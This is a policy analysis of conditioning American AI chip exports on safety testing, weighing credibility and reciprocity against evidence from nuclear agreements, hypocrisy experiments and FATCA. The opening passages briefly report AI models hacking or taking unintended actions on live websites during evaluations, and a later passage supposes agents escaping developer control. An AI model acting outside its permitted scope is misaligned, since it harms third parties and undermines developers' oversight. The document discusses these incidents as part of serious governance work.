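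The damage an accident can do also depends on the model's capability. A model that hacks poorly cannot break into much, even if its developer forgets to disconnect it. The strongest models are American, so an average accident at a leading American company may currently do more damage than one at a newer company in the Gulf, even if the Gulf company is more careless. This is a reason to tie safety duties to what a model can do, which would mean starting with frontier developers, most of which are in the United States.

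A testing condition on foreign buyers would also have to reflect how these accidents happened, because they all occurred during the kind of testing it would require. If Washington required an inexperienced company to test its models for hacking skill without also requiring a sealed test environment, it could cause the intrusions it wanted to prevent. Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations in October, after finding more cases in which Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites. A requirement to isolate such tests would suit developers in Abu Dhabi and San Francisco equally well, and concerns about diversion, theft or access don't justify imposing it on only one of them.

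## Whether a double standard weakens the demand in practice

A testing condition could be legitimate and even-handed and still achieve little if the buyers who signed it did not take it seriously. *Credibility* is the degree to which others believe that a government's demand is sincere and that the government will enforce and maintain it. Critics of one-way terms predict that Washington would lose credibility by applying a double standard. Nobody has tested this prediction on chips, but researchers have run experiments on hypocrisy, and the United States has more than fifty years of experience with unequal nuclear agreements.

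### Refusal, evasion and doubt

A double standard could weaken the demand in three ways. A buyer might *refuse* the terms and order from Huawei instead, or do without. It might sign and then *evade* them, for example by running tests that no model could fail and sending Washington a long report. Or it might *doubt* that the terms will last, and put off hiring testers because it expects the condition to be dropped under a new president or in return for a large enough order.

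The rival view is that leverage determines whether the demand succeeds, because buyers who need the goods will accept unequal terms whatever they think of them. The UAE, for example, has already accepted a list of approved chip recipients under which the approval of its own company G42 expires but those of eight American companies do not.

A rough calculation shows how far leverage reaches. Suppose American chips are worth 100 to a Gulf developer, and the best alternative supply is worth 60. The developer will put up with any terms that cost it less than 40. If honest testing costs 10, resentment at unequal treatment would have to add another 30 before the developer walked away. Much less is needed to make it cheat. Evasion saves the 10, while getting caught and cut off costs 40. If p is the probability of that happening, the developer tests honestly only when

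40p > 10, that is, when p is above 25 per cent.

If its estimate of p falls from 40 to 20 per cent, the developer will still sign the commitment but will no longer test. Leverage can therefore get a developer to sign a commitment that it does not keep.

A double standard can lower p because a government that thought testing important enough to end a valuable sale would presumably require it at home. If it doesn't, a buyer may conclude that it would continue the sale despite a violation. This inference is plausible but not certain, since governments often enforce rules against foreigners that they would not impose on their own voters.

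Buyers have other reasons to doubt that the terms will last. The Trump administration abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule four months after its predecessor announced it, and in January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security dropped its presumption against selling H200s to China. A buyer who saw both reversals might expect a testing condition to be short-lived even if every American developer had the same duty.

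### Hypocrisy as an asset

The best-known theory of how hypocrisy harms a great power comes from the political scientists Henry Farrell and Martha Finnemore. They published "The End of Hypocrisy" in *Foreign Affairs* in 2013, after Edward Snowden leaked documents about American surveillance. In a passage that Hot Air's *The end of U.S. hypocrisy* (2013) reproduces, they argue that American hypocrisy matters more than that of other countries because most of the world lives within an order that the United States built and that depends on liberal ideas as well as American power.

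Unusually, Farrell and Finnemore regarded hypocrisy as a strategic resource, because it let Washington break its own rules now and then while its allies looked away. According to the extract in *Hypocrisy (Is The Greatest Luxury)* (2013), a post on the blog Crooked Timber, when leaks expose a clash between American words and deeds, allies find it harder to overlook the conduct and adversaries find it easier to justify their own. Farrell and Finnemore thought the United States might eventually have to follow the principles it promoted.

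Michael A. Cohen, then at the Century Foundation, a think tank, disagreed in an exchange that Farrell (2014) posted in *More on US hypocrisy*. The original essay had predicted that other countries would ignore Washington's distinction between Chinese theft of commercial secrets and its own hacking of military targets. Cohen replied in *Hypocrisy Hype* that if the distinction is genuine, the accusation of hypocrisy has no merit. This answers the accusation well, but the prediction less well. The United States may have a sound reason for asking more of a developer its investigators can't reach, but that reason doesn't make the demand more credible unless the developer's government believes it.

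It is also hard to tell how much of a government's reluctance is due to the demanding state's hypocrisy. Drezner, in *Hypocrisy and Cynicism in World Politics*, notes that Washington rallied support for Ukraine by appealing to the norm against annexing territory by force, and sees the war in Gaza as exposing perhaps the deepest hypocrisy in American foreign policy. But most governments in Africa, Asia and Latin America had declined to join the sanctions on Russia well before the war in Gaza began in October 2023. The double standard over Gaza may have hurt Washington later, but it cannot explain their original decision.

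In a later essay, *Hypocrisy is a Useful Tool in Foreign Affairs*, Farrell and Finnemore describe hypocrisy as a middle course between abandoning all ideals and refusing to deal with any government that does wrong. They complain that President Trump is too crude to practise it. On AI, the administration hardly pretends to hold its own developers to strict rules, so there is no secret to leak. Many buyers would see a safety condition on chips as a plain use of power. They might still obey it, but would have little reason to do more than the minimum.

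### Experiments on hypocrisy

In *Why Do We Hate Hypocrites?*, Jordan and colleagues (2017) proposed that condemning a wrong signals that the speaker does not commit it, and that people resent hypocrites because they feel deceived when they learn otherwise.

In the first study, 619 people read short stories about wrongs such as doping in a track team or cheating in a chemistry exam. They thought better of a character who condemned the wrong, but only if they did not know how that character behaved. The third study, with 451 people, compared characters who all did the same minor wrong, such as downloading music illegally. Some had condemned it beforehand (the hypocrites), some had falsely denied doing it (the liars) and some had said nothing. Participants rated the hypocrites about a quarter of a standard deviation below the liars, and the liars more than half a standard deviation below those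 who had said nothing. A replication with 338 people found a similar penalty for lying but no clear difference between liars and hypocrites, though its sample was too small to settle that comparison.

The fourth study, the most relevant to governments, included "honest hypocrites", characters who condemned a wrong but admitted that they sometimes committed it. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *We Dislike Hypocrites Because They Deceive Us*, participants thought them no worse than people who did the same thing and judged nobody. A fifth study found that admitting to a different, equally serious wrong did not help. If people judge governments at all the way participants judged these characters, a Commerce Secretary who said "we have failed to pass such a law ourselves" would lose less goodwill than one who praised American safety practice.

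Chow and Levin applied the question to foreign policy in *The Diplomacy of Whataboutism and US Foreign Policy Attitudes* (2024). Whataboutism means answering criticism by pointing to the critic's own misdeeds. In August and September 2021, they surveyed 2,452 American adults, who read two invented news stories set in 2027. In one, a foreign government mistreated refugees, and in the other it secretly funded a candidate's campaign in a French election. In each, the United States condemned the act and promised to punish it. The accused country was Russia, Turkey or Germany, chosen at random, and its spokesperson declined to comment, denied the charge or accused the United States of a double standard. According to the stories, independent fact-checkers had confirmed what the spokesperson said about the United States.

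The table gives the effect of each kind of accusation, in percentage points, compared with no comment.

| American misdeed in the reply | Approval of US conduct | Support for sanctions |
|---|---|---|
| Similar and recent | −18 | −10 |
| Similar but decades old | −13 | −9 |
| Unrelated (torture of terrorism suspects) | −7 | No significant change |

Approval fell by about the same amount whether the reply came from Russia (21 points) or Germany (22 points). Chow and Levin estimate that nearly a third of the loss occurred because respondents stopped believing that the American criticism reflected a real commitment. Doubts about whether the United States was the right country to police others explained about 12 per cent. These shares depend on strong statistical assumptions, but their ranking is relevant here because it suggests that doubts about sincerity matter more than doubts about moral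 standing.

In January 2022 they repeated the experiment with 3,200 people and added replies from the US government. In the election story, no reply helped, whether the spokesperson dismissed the accusation, claimed better motives or said that the United States had reviewed its policies. In the refugee story, pointing to America's wider record of helping refugees won back 8 points of approval, and admitting the problem while describing reforms won back 11. The refugee result fits the finding about honest hypocrites, but the election result suggests that candour does not always work.

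A dispute over chips could easily provoke the most damaging kind of reply, one that cites similar and recent American conduct. If Washington punished an Emirati company for skipping a test, Abu Dhabi could truthfully reply that no federal law requires American companies to run one. But all the study's participants were American, so it shows how a double standard might weaken support in the United States for enforcing the terms, rather than how a foreign buyer would respond. Even that effect might be slight, because few voters follow disputes over export licences.

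### Foreign publics and foreign ministries

Research on foreign publics is mixed. *Public responses to foreign protectionism* (2023) reports three survey experiments in China, in which learning about American trade barriers made respondents less supportive of trade. Parallel experiments on technology cooperation and a survey experiment in Argentina produced the same pattern. Part of the reaction was a wish to retaliate against the United States in particular.

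*Call Me By Your Name* (Gruffydd-Jones, 2025) reports two survey experiments in China that gave respondents news about racial discrimination in the United States. They thought worse of the United States and better of their own country, as the Chinese authorities would have hoped. Less expectedly, they also became more supportive of policies to protect minorities, and more likely to think that minorities suffered discrimination in China. The news drew attention to the norm against discrimination even as it damaged the standing of a country that promotes it.

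Something similar could happen with AI. News that OpenAI had lost control of its agents might make Malaysians trust American companies less and want testing more. But Gruffydd-Jones stresses that the norm of racial equality is strong, and that news of violations usually comes with worldwide criticism. There is no comparable norm yet on testing frontier models, and a government that openly rejects strict rules may weaken a new norm more than it would weaken an old one by breaking it and apologising.

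None of these surveys covered an actual negotiation. Participants risked nothing by answering, whereas a minister who rejects American terms may lose a data centre worth billions of dollars. Citizens' influence over their governments also varies widely. The rulers of the UAE can sign an unpopular agreement more easily than the governments of Brazil or Malaysia, which must win elections. Surveys can still show how much political damage a government would suffer at home by giving in. Where the public resents a double standard, a government has reason to demand something in return, keep the terms quiet or enforce them half-heartedly. The Munich Security Brief *Standard Deviation* (2024) describes a corresponding problem for Western governments, which feed cynicism about international rules when they ignore charges of hypocrisy, though many fear that admitting inconsistency would help the opponents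 of those rules.

### The nuclear bargain

Nuclear policy offers the best evidence about what governments do, rather than what citizens think. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, is openly unequal. It recognises as nuclear-weapon states only those that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, which are the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. Every other member promises never to acquire nuclear weapons and accepts inspections to verify this. In return, the treaty affirms their right to peaceful nuclear energy, and Article VI commits all members to negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament.

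More than fifty years after the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect, the five nuclear-weapon states it recognizes still have their weapons, yet nearly every country belongs to it. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. In 1995 the members extended the treaty indefinitely, so the states without weapons lost the leverage that a renewal date would have given them. On the face of it, this strongly supports the view that countries will live with a double standard.

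Disarmament advocates reply that cooperation would be better still if the nuclear states kept their side of the bargain. In *Nuclear Disarmament and Nonproliferation* (2012), the political scientist Jeffrey Knopf found that both camps had oversimplified how disarmament might affect nonproliferation. Disarmament might encourage other states to do their part, strengthen the norm against nuclear weapons or help its supporters in domestic debates. It might also lead an ally that relies on American weapons for protection to consider building its own. Knopf concluded that progress on disarmament would probably help, but that its effect would be modest compared with other influences on a state's choices.

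Brazil, for example, declared in its 2008 national defence strategy that it would accept no further restrictions under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty until the nuclear states had made progress on disarming. It has refused to sign the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access. But Brazil also has commercial reasons to keep inspectors away from its enrichment technology, so an outsider cannot tell how much of its refusal comes from principle. Whatever its reasons, Brazil stayed in the treaty and declined only the extra demand.

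Matthew Kroenig tested the connection statistically in *US Nuclear Weapons and Non-Proliferation* (2016). The American stockpile has shrunk from more than 31,000 warheads in 1967 to fewer than 4,000 today. If other states cared about its size, their behaviour should have changed as it shrank. Kroenig found no sign that the size of the arsenal affected whether states pursued nuclear weapons, helped others to get them or voted for non-proliferation measures at the UN Security Council.

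This counts against a large effect, but the United States had thousands of warheads throughout the period, so Kroenig could compare larger double standards only with smaller ones and couldn't test what happens without one. Other governments may also judge Washington's sincerity by its treaties and statements rather than by its number of warheads.

Nicholas Miller's *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014) supports the leverage view more directly. Sanctions seem to fail more often than they do because observers look mainly at the countries that defied them. Miller argues that after the United States made its threat of sanctions credible in the late 1970s, states that depended on it seldom started nuclear weapons programmes. They gave way to the United States even though it was keeping its own nuclear weapons, because it had shown that it would impose sanctions and they had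 a lot to lose.

The resentment persisted. In 2017, 122 states voted to adopt a treaty banning nuclear weapons, over the objections of every nuclear power. Most of these states had kept their promises under the NPT for decades. They responded to the double standard less by breaking the old rules than by resisting new ones and putting their diplomatic effort into a rival treaty.

### The agreement with the United Arab Emirates

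The UAE has already negotiated once with Washington over unequal terms for another powerful technology, nuclear power. Under section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act, the United States must conclude a formal agreement with a country before American companies can export reactors or nuclear fuel to it. These "123 agreements" always forbid the recipient to enrich or reprocess *American* material without US consent. Enrichment turns natural uranium into reactor fuel and reprocessing extracts plutonium from used fuel, but either can also supply material for a bomb.

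The Emirati agreement went further. In April 2008 the UAE published a nuclear policy renouncing enrichment and reprocessing on its own soil, whatever the material's origin. The Bush administration signed a 123 agreement in January 2009. The Obama administration negotiated a revised text that made the policy a legal obligation, signed it in May, and brought it into force that December. If the UAE builds an enrichment plant, the United States can end cooperation and demand the return of what it has supplied. The UAE also wrote the ban into its own law. American officials came to call the agreement the "gold standard", although the United States made no matching promise and uranium enrichment continues on American soil.

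The UAE accepted inequality with the United States but guarded against getting worse terms than neighbours such as Saudi Arabia. In minutes attached to the agreement, the United States promised terms no less favourable than those it gave any other non-nuclear-weapon state in the Middle East. If a neighbour gets a better deal, the UAE may ask for the details and for consultations on amending its own agreement. The clause does not cancel the enrichment ban automatically, but it gives the UAE a strong case for renegotiating the ban.

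The UAE's promise not to enrich uranium was tested in 2015, when the United States and other powers agreed to let Iran keep enriching within limits. Ed Royce, who then chaired the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said the Emirati ambassador had complained to him in a call that "your worst enemy has achieved this right to enrich". The deal was not a 123 agreement, so it did not trigger the clause, and the Emirati embassy said its government had not formally changed its position. The UAE has kept its promise, and the four reactors that a South Korean consortium built at Barakah now supply about a quarter of the country's electricity.

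Leverage explains only part of this. The UAE had other suppliers in 2009, although the Korean design used American technology and so needed Washington's cooperation. The UAE also gave up little of practical value, because a country with four reactors can buy enriched fuel far more cheaply than make it. And it had renounced enrichment in its own policy before signing anything, partly to convince the world that its programme was peaceful. The promise served the UAE's own interests, which made it much easier to keep even without a matching one from the United States.

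### Saudi Arabia's refusal

Saudi Arabia had more to lose from the same demand and resisted it. In a 2008 memorandum with the United States, the kingdom said it intended to rely on the international market for nuclear fuel. It later changed its mind and refused for more than a decade to make a binding commitment not to enrich uranium. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman said in 2018 that if Iran developed a nuclear bomb, Saudi Arabia would follow as soon as possible. In January 2025 the energy minister, Prince Abdulaziz bin Salman, said of the kingdom's uranium, "We will enrich it and we will sell it".

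Washington relaxed its demands on Saudi Arabia. In November 2025, during the crown prince's visit to the White House, the two governments signed a declaration that they had completed negotiations on civil nuclear cooperation. According to press reports in February 2026, a document the administration had sent to Congress described a planned agreement that would not require Saudi Arabia to adopt the Additional Protocol. The agreement would rely instead on a bilateral safeguards arrangement and leave room for enrichment, the reports said. An agreement on those terms would give the UAE grounds to invoke its clause.

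Saudi leaders wanted enrichment for security and prestige, and they compared themselves with Iran much more than with the United States, so their refusal should not be attributed to American hypocrisy. They also had more bargaining power than the UAE, because Chinese, Russian, French and South Korean companies were interested in the work and Washington wanted Saudi cooperation on other matters. The kingdom would probably still have wanted an enrichment plant if the United States had closed all its own.

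Other negotiations fit this pattern. Taiwan, which relies on the United States for its defence, accepted a binding ban in 2014. Jordan resisted one, and Vietnam settled for a non-binding statement of intent. The United States kept the same privilege for itself in each case, so its double standard cannot explain why some governments accepted the ban and others did not. Better explanations are how much each government depended on the United States, what it stood to lose and what its neighbours had obtained.

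### What Trump told leaders in Shenzhen

President Trump spoke about AI at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, the day the November chip rule took effect. The rule singles out five countries for licences, and all except Brazil belong to APEC.

News organisations reported one important word of Trump's remarks differently. Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026), which carried a Bloomberg story, quotes him as saying that the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation". IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026) has the same wording, taken from the White House press pool, the small group of journalists who report on an event for the others. Three other reports have "globalist" instead of "robust": Hürriyet Daily News' *'US opposes globalist regulation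 of AI'* (2026), from AFP; CBS News' *Trump and Xi speak at APEC summit* (2026); and the Associated Press story by Castillo and Kurtenbach (2026), *APEC serves as a backdrop for big power politics*. "Globalist" is probably right, since these three outlets agree on it and an early pool report could easily contain a mishearing.

Whether Trump opposed "globalist" or "robust" regulation matters to a government that Washington might ask to regulate. Opposition to "globalist" regulation, meaning international rules, would leave Malaysia free to pass a strict law of its own, while opposition to "robust" regulation would cover that law too. In both versions, however, Trump goes on to reject "anything to control and stifle SI", meaning AI, and adds that "we won't allow that to happen". He also said that the technology had "some bad elements" which needed very careful management, but according to IANS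 the excerpts named no new action or rule.

Suppose the Commerce Department asked Malaysia next year to require safety tests at every data centre with American chips. The Malaysian government would have to spend time in parliament and overcome objections from industry, including some American cloud companies. Its officials could reasonably worry that the president would denounce the finished law as an attempt to stifle AI. They would do better to publish a short code of practice and wait. This doubt weakens the demand, and it arises more from a president who speaks against the kind of rule his officials would be requesting than from the absence of an American statute.

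A speech is weaker evidence than conduct, though. The same administration put export controls on two Anthropic models in June and tightened its chip rules the week of the summit. Foreign officials who watch what Washington does would conclude that it is serious about hacking and Chinese access to chips. They would find much less evidence that it would cut off a good customer for failing to test whether a model can help someone grow a pathogen.

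China used the summit to present itself differently. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Xi Jinping called for AI to remain under human control. Castillo and Kurtenbach write that Xi and other Asian leaders wanted AI to be fairly shared and regulated. In *China's Xi and other Asian leaders say Asia-Pacific must embrace open trade*, Kurtenbach and Castillo (2026) quote George Chen of the consultancy The Asia Group, who thought China wanted to look like a partner in contrast to "Washington's more restrictive approach". Beijing can also point out that since 2023 it has required companies to register public chatbots and assess their security, although those rules mostly concern political content. All this makes it easier to portray an American demand for safety as a pretext, though it doesn't give buyers a chip as good as Nvidia's.

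### From reactors to chips

The nuclear record is most useful for judging whether buyers will refuse a condition. A buyer that depends on American chips will probably accept a testing condition, much as the UAE accepted the enrichment ban, because testing is a small burden compared with losing the supply. A limit on the size of training runs is more like asking Saudi Arabia to give up enrichment. It would prevent a company from building the frontier models it bought the chips for, and the company could object that no American developer faces such a limit. That company is much more likely to refuse and to look for other suppliers.

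Leverage may also fade sooner with chips than with reactors. A reactor runs for sixty years and ties its owner to a small group of suppliers for parts and fuel, while a chip is outdated within a few years. For now this helps Washington, since a buyer that defies it can expect to miss the next generation. But each new generation also gives buyers a chance to switch, and if Chinese chips improve, they can leave more easily than the owner of a half-built reactor could.

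The nuclear record is much less informative about evasion. An enrichment plant is a large building full of specialised machines, and inspectors know what to look for. But an AI developer can make a safety test easier to pass by choosing undemanding questions, making little effort to draw out the model's capabilities, or testing an earlier version. Compliance with a testing condition therefore depends far more on goodwill, which a double standard erodes. The experiments on hypocrisy may be a better guide here than the nuclear treaties, even though the participants were ordinary citizens.

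Nuclear and AI rules also differ in who benefits from compliance. A country that gives up nuclear weapons gains some safety if its neighbours do the same, so it has its own reasons to want the system to work. Testing an AI model in Abu Dhabi mostly protects people elsewhere. An Emirati developer also benefits, since it would not want its model to attack its customers, but it has less reason than an NPT member to tolerate unequal terms.

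Doubt about whether its conditions will last is the problem Washington could most easily reduce. The Emirati nuclear agreement has a thirty-year term, was reviewed by Congress and has survived three changes of president. Conditions on chip exports, by contrast, rest on rules that the Commerce Department can rewrite quickly. A testing condition would be more credible in a long-term agreement, with its own clause guaranteeing equal terms for neighbouring countries, than in an export licence, even if Congress never passed a testing law for American companies.

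If the bureau made model testing a condition of G42's renewal next April, G42 would probably sign and then ask whether Humain, its Saudi rival, had to sign as well. How carefully G42 tested its models would depend on whether it expected anyone in Washington to read the results and act on them.

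## Reciprocal obligations

G42 might also ask what American developers had signed. Washington would have a good answer if it had made the commitment mutual. *Reciprocity* means that each side accepts obligations because the other does. A sale of chips on condition of testing is not reciprocal in this sense, even if both sides profit, because the American side takes on no duty to test anything.

### Specific and diffuse reciprocity

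Keohane (1986), in *Reciprocity in International Relations*, distinguished two meanings of reciprocity. In *specific reciprocity*, named partners exchange things of equivalent value, as when two governments cut their tariffs on each other's steel by the same amount. In *diffuse reciprocity*, the partner may be a whole group, members measure equivalence less strictly, and they contribute largely because they accept a general obligation to do so.

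Specific reciprocity suits governments that distrust each other, since either can stop when the other does, but they may keep arguing about what counts as equal. Diffuse reciprocity avoids those arguments but makes it easier for a member to benefit without contributing. A testing agreement between Washington and Abu Dhabi would be specific, while O'Keefe's club of chip-controlling states, all with the same domestic rules, would be closer to diffuse.

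Reciprocal obligations can be identical, equivalent or staged. *Identical* obligations put the same duty on both sides in the same words. *Equivalent* obligations differ in form but have a comparable effect. Under *staged* obligations, one side acts now and the other promises to follow. *Who owes whom, how much, and when?* (2002), a study of Russian-American relations from 1947 to 1997, argues that governments that care about both the value and the timing of concessions may still be content with an exchange that is clearly unbalanced in one of the two. That leaves room for staged obligations, provided the second side keeps its promise.

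Very unequal partners sometimes accept an unequal exchange. In a note on patrons and clients, Keohane mentions patrons who give more goods than they receive and take the difference in political deference. Washington's reasons for favouring the UAE, which include its help against Iran, somewhat resemble this arrangement. But deference does not make a model safer, nor does it address an Emirati developer's complaint that its Californian competitor is exempt from the test.

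### The American offer to nuclear inspectors

The United States has faced that complaint before. In 1967, during the negotiations on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, Japan and the European Community's members without nuclear weapons objected to a draft that opened only the non-nuclear states' civil sites to inspection by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The history of the episode in *Agreement Between the United States of America and the International Atomic Energy Agency*, from the State Department's Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation, describes their worry as commercial. They feared that inspectors would interfere with the efficient running of a plant and might learn its trade secrets, while American competitors would face neither problem.

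President Lyndon Johnson replied on 2 December 1967 that the United States was not asking other countries to accept safeguards that it was unwilling to accept itself. It would let the agency inspect all American nuclear activities except those with "direct national security significance". Britain made a similar offer two days later. The department credits the offers with bringing in important industrial countries, and notes that West Germany and Japan said publicly how much the offers mattered.

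The resulting treaty, known as the voluntary-offer agreement, works as follows:

1. The United States gives the agency a list of eligible sites, leaving out those tied to national security. It can remove a site later if the site takes on such work.
2. The agency chooses which of the listed sites to inspect.
3. Inspectors follow the procedures they use at similar plants in countries without nuclear weapons.
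4. The agency keeps what it learns confidential. If the United States considers a design especially sensitive, inspectors examine it on American premises and take no copy away.

The United States and Britain had as many eligible sites as all the non-nuclear states put together, so the agency would have had to double its safeguards budget to inspect them all. Australia proposed full inspections only for plants of advanced design or those that mattered to international competition, and the agency adopted these criteria.

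Inspectors visited few of the eligible sites. In *IAEA Domestic Inspections in the US*, White-Horton and Lane count about 300 eligible sites in 2017 and over 700 inspections since 1981, at only about 20 sites. Most of the inspections took place after 1994 at five Energy Department sites where the government was storing or diluting surplus weapons material. These inspections had little to do with the Japanese complaint. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *U.S. – IAEA Safeguards Agreement* reports that by 2020 inspectors had visited twelve of the more than 250 listed sites that the commission licenses.

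In the early years, though, the agency focused on the kind of plants the complaint was about. It rotated its inspections among commercial plants, and by the end of 1984 it had selected every American factory making fuel for power reactors, either for inspection or for lighter record-keeping and reporting requirements. These factories competed with German and Japanese ones. The agency even got limited unannounced access to the centrifuge halls of an enrichment plant in Portsmouth, Ohio, before the Energy Department cancelled the project in 1985.

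The American offer to accept nuclear inspections put the same burden on the United States as on other countries, but it did not limit American weapons. The United States had made no promise to limit them and may move material from an inspected site to a secret one whenever it likes, so inspectors had no violation to find. An AI safety test in Texas would be more useful, because the danger it checks for exists there as much as in Abu Dhabi.

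The same pattern recurred after the Gulf War of 1991, when the world learned how much of its nuclear programme Iraq had hidden. The agency drew up a Model Additional Protocol, which requires states to declare more and gives inspectors wider access. Many non-nuclear states urged the United States, the protocol's strongest proponent, to accept it as well. The United States signed its own version in June 1998, with a broad exclusion. According to the papers President George W. Bush sent to the Senate with the protocol, *U.S.-IAEA Safeguards Agreement* (2002), the United States alone decides when access would touch on national security. It may also use "managed access" to restrict what inspectors see at sensitive sites on security grounds, a right that non-nuclear states lack.

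According to those papers, the American signature was a significant factor in many other states' early decision to accept the protocol. The administration had a reason to say so, since it wanted the Senate's consent, but 61 states had signed by the end of March 2002. In the U.S. Code, Congress describes American participation as "completely voluntary". The two sides were still not equal, but it seems to have been enough that American companies carried some of the same burden, under the same procedures, where they competed with foreign ones.

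### American tax law and foreign banks

In tax policy, Washington made a one-sided demand and got its way. Congress passed the Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act (FATCA) in March 2010 to find Americans who hid money abroad. Foreign banks must report their American clients' accounts to the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) or risk losing 30 per cent of their income from American sources to a withholding tax. Many countries' laws forbade such reports, so their governments signed agreements to collect the data from banks and pass it to the IRS. The Congressional Research Service's *The Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act (FATCA)* (2022) counts agreements with 113 countries.

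Some of these agreements are reciprocal on paper. According to The Tax Adviser, an accountants' magazine, the reciprocal version commits the United States to share what it already collects about foreigners' American accounts, and to pursue regulations and support legislation that would make the exchange equivalent. The commitment to reach equivalence has no deadline or penalty. A decade after the agreements began, the Internal Revenue Service still received more information than it gave. According to the Congressional Research Service, officials cannot collect the account balances and names of real owners needed for full reciprocity unless Congress authorises it.

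More than 100 countries have adopted the common reporting standard, a reciprocal system that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) modelled partly on the American one. The United States has not joined, but it says it intends to work towards the OECD's crypto-asset reporting rules by 2029, according to Forbes' *Offshore Crypto* (2025). Bloomberg Law's *Business Input on US Treasury Crypto Rules to Inform OECD Tweaks* (2026) reports that the OECD was still waiting for the Treasury's regulations in April 2026.

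Tax havens signed because of the threatened tax, even though they expected to lose foreign capital, according to *The redistributive impact of hypocrisy in international taxation* (Hakelberg and Schaub, 2018). The paper rejects the usual explanation that states cooperate because they expect joint gains. *The Hypocritical Hegemon* (Hakelberg, 2020) attributes other governments' agreement to US market power, since no other government controls such large financial and consumer markets. The parallel with chips is close, and it supports the view that buyers will sign unequal terms when refusing would harm them enough.

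Hakelberg and Schaub compared what banks in havens and in other countries owed to foreign customers before and after 2010. In a summary for the Tax Justice Network, a campaign group, Hakelberg (2017) reports that havens on average lost more of this money to the new reporting system than to the financial crisis of 2008. The gap between havens and other countries widened when they counted the United States among the latter, which suggests that money moved to places where nobody reported it. Delaware and South Dakota, for example, could still offer secrecy when Switzerland no longer could.

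The comparison cannot show how much of the American inflow came from secrecy. Routine exchanges under the common standard began only in 2017, so depositors who moved between 2010 and 2014 were responding to American demands or anticipating the exchanges. The Congressional Research Service also cites a study that found investment from havens into the United States fell by 21 per cent between 2012 and 2015, probably because Americans had been routing their own money home through the havens.

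The arrangement had drawbacks for the United States too. The European Union criticised its failure to reciprocate, and some banks became reluctant to serve Americans living abroad. The data were also poor. GAO, Congress's audit office, found in *Foreign Asset Reporting* (2019) that the tax authorities had trouble matching foreign banks' reports with American taxpayers. Resentment may not be the cause, because many people born in the United States who live abroad barely know that they are citizens. The audit covered the burden on Americans, but *Should the United States Adopt CRS?* points out that it did not mention foreigners who evade tax in their own countries by keeping money in American banks.

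If Abu Dhabi had to test frontier models and Texas did not, a developer could avoid the test by renting computing power in Texas. The rule would then shift untested training to America instead of reducing it. Some Americans might welcome the business, but people in other countries would be no safer.

One welcome effect of FATCA was that it forced tax havens to repeal the secrecy laws they had used to refuse other countries' requests, which helped the OECD build a system in which everyone but the United States reciprocates. An unequal American demand for safety tests might likewise leave the rest of the world with its own testing system, in which Washington would have little say.

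### A training run in Texas and one in Abu Dhabi

Suppose the United States and the UAE agree on a clause covering every training run above 10^26 operations on their territory. One developer trains such a model in Texas and another in Abu Dhabi, each on 50,000 H100s. At 40 per cent of full speed, each run takes a little over eight weeks. Both models then fail the same test by giving a novice usable instructions for growing a pathogen. The table shows one possible version of the clause in each form.

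| | Identical | Equivalent | Staged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives notice | Each developer tells its own government 30 days before training; the governments tell each other | The same | Abu Dhabi: the same, from the first shipment. Texas: only federal suppliers until 2029, then everyone |
| Who tests | CAISI in Texas and an Emirati agency in Abu Dhabi, using one test | Abu Dhabi: the Emirati agency. Texas: an independent auditor, to a standard both governments accept | Abu Dhabi: the Emirati agency. Texas: CAISI, for federal suppliers until 2029, then for everyone |
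| What the governments share | Method, score and planned correction | The same, plus the auditor's certificate | The same, for every model tested |
| What follows a failed test | No release until the model passes | Abu Dhabi: no release. Texas: a heavy fine for releasing without a certificate | Abu Dhabi: no release. Texas: federal agencies refuse the model until 2029, then no release |

In every version, the governments withhold the weights and the model's answers, because anyone who obtained the answers could use them as instructions. The clause must also count all the computation used to train a model, across every country where it is trained. Otherwise a developer could perform 6 × 10^25 operations in Texas, move the half-trained model to Abu Dhabi and perform 5 × 10^25 more, exceeding the threshold in total but not in either place.

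*Identical* obligations would require both developers to hold their models back, correct them and take the test again. The Emirati agency can enforce this through the terms on which its developer got the chips, but CAISI has no such power. If the two governments signed the clause and did nothing else, it would be enforceable only against the Emirati developer, and the Texan developer could release its model despite CAISI's findings.

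*Equivalent* obligations let the United States use a method that fits its own legal system, but someone has to compare the results. Suppose releasing the model three months earlier is worth $200 million to the Texan developer. If it paid a $1 million fine, California's maximum for a violation, it would still gain $199 million. A $400 million fine would deter a developer that cares only about money if it thought it was more likely than not to pay. Only the larger fine comes close to the effect of the Emirati ban. Washington could also compensate the UAE in another way, such as with a guaranteed supply of chips. Both governments might consider that fair, but the Texan model would stay on the market.

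Under *staged* obligations, the Emirati developer has to hold its model back in 2027, while its Texan rival loses its federal customers but can still sell to everyone else. From 2029, both must hold their models back. The agreement therefore needs to specify what happens if Congress has passed nothing by then. Releasing Abu Dhabi from its duty to test would punish the wrong people, since the pathogen would be just as dangerous. It would be better to penalize Washington by letting the Emirati agency keep testing but stop sending its results, and the developer's chip approvals could run to the end of their term without further conditions.

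### What a president can promise without Congress

The president can make a treaty with the consent of two-thirds of the Senate, or an agreement with the approval of a majority in both houses. The president can also act alone, by signing an executive agreement on matters within existing presidential powers or by making a political commitment with no legal force. A foreign government may see the same signature on all four, but they bind the United States to very different degrees.

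A president acting alone can promise what the executive branch will do. CAISI can test models that developers volunteer, federal agencies can refuse to buy untested ones, and the Commerce Department can publish the terms on which it will grant chip licences. But CAISI would probably need a developer's consent to send a model's test scores to Abu Dhabi, because the Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose a company's confidential information without legal authority.

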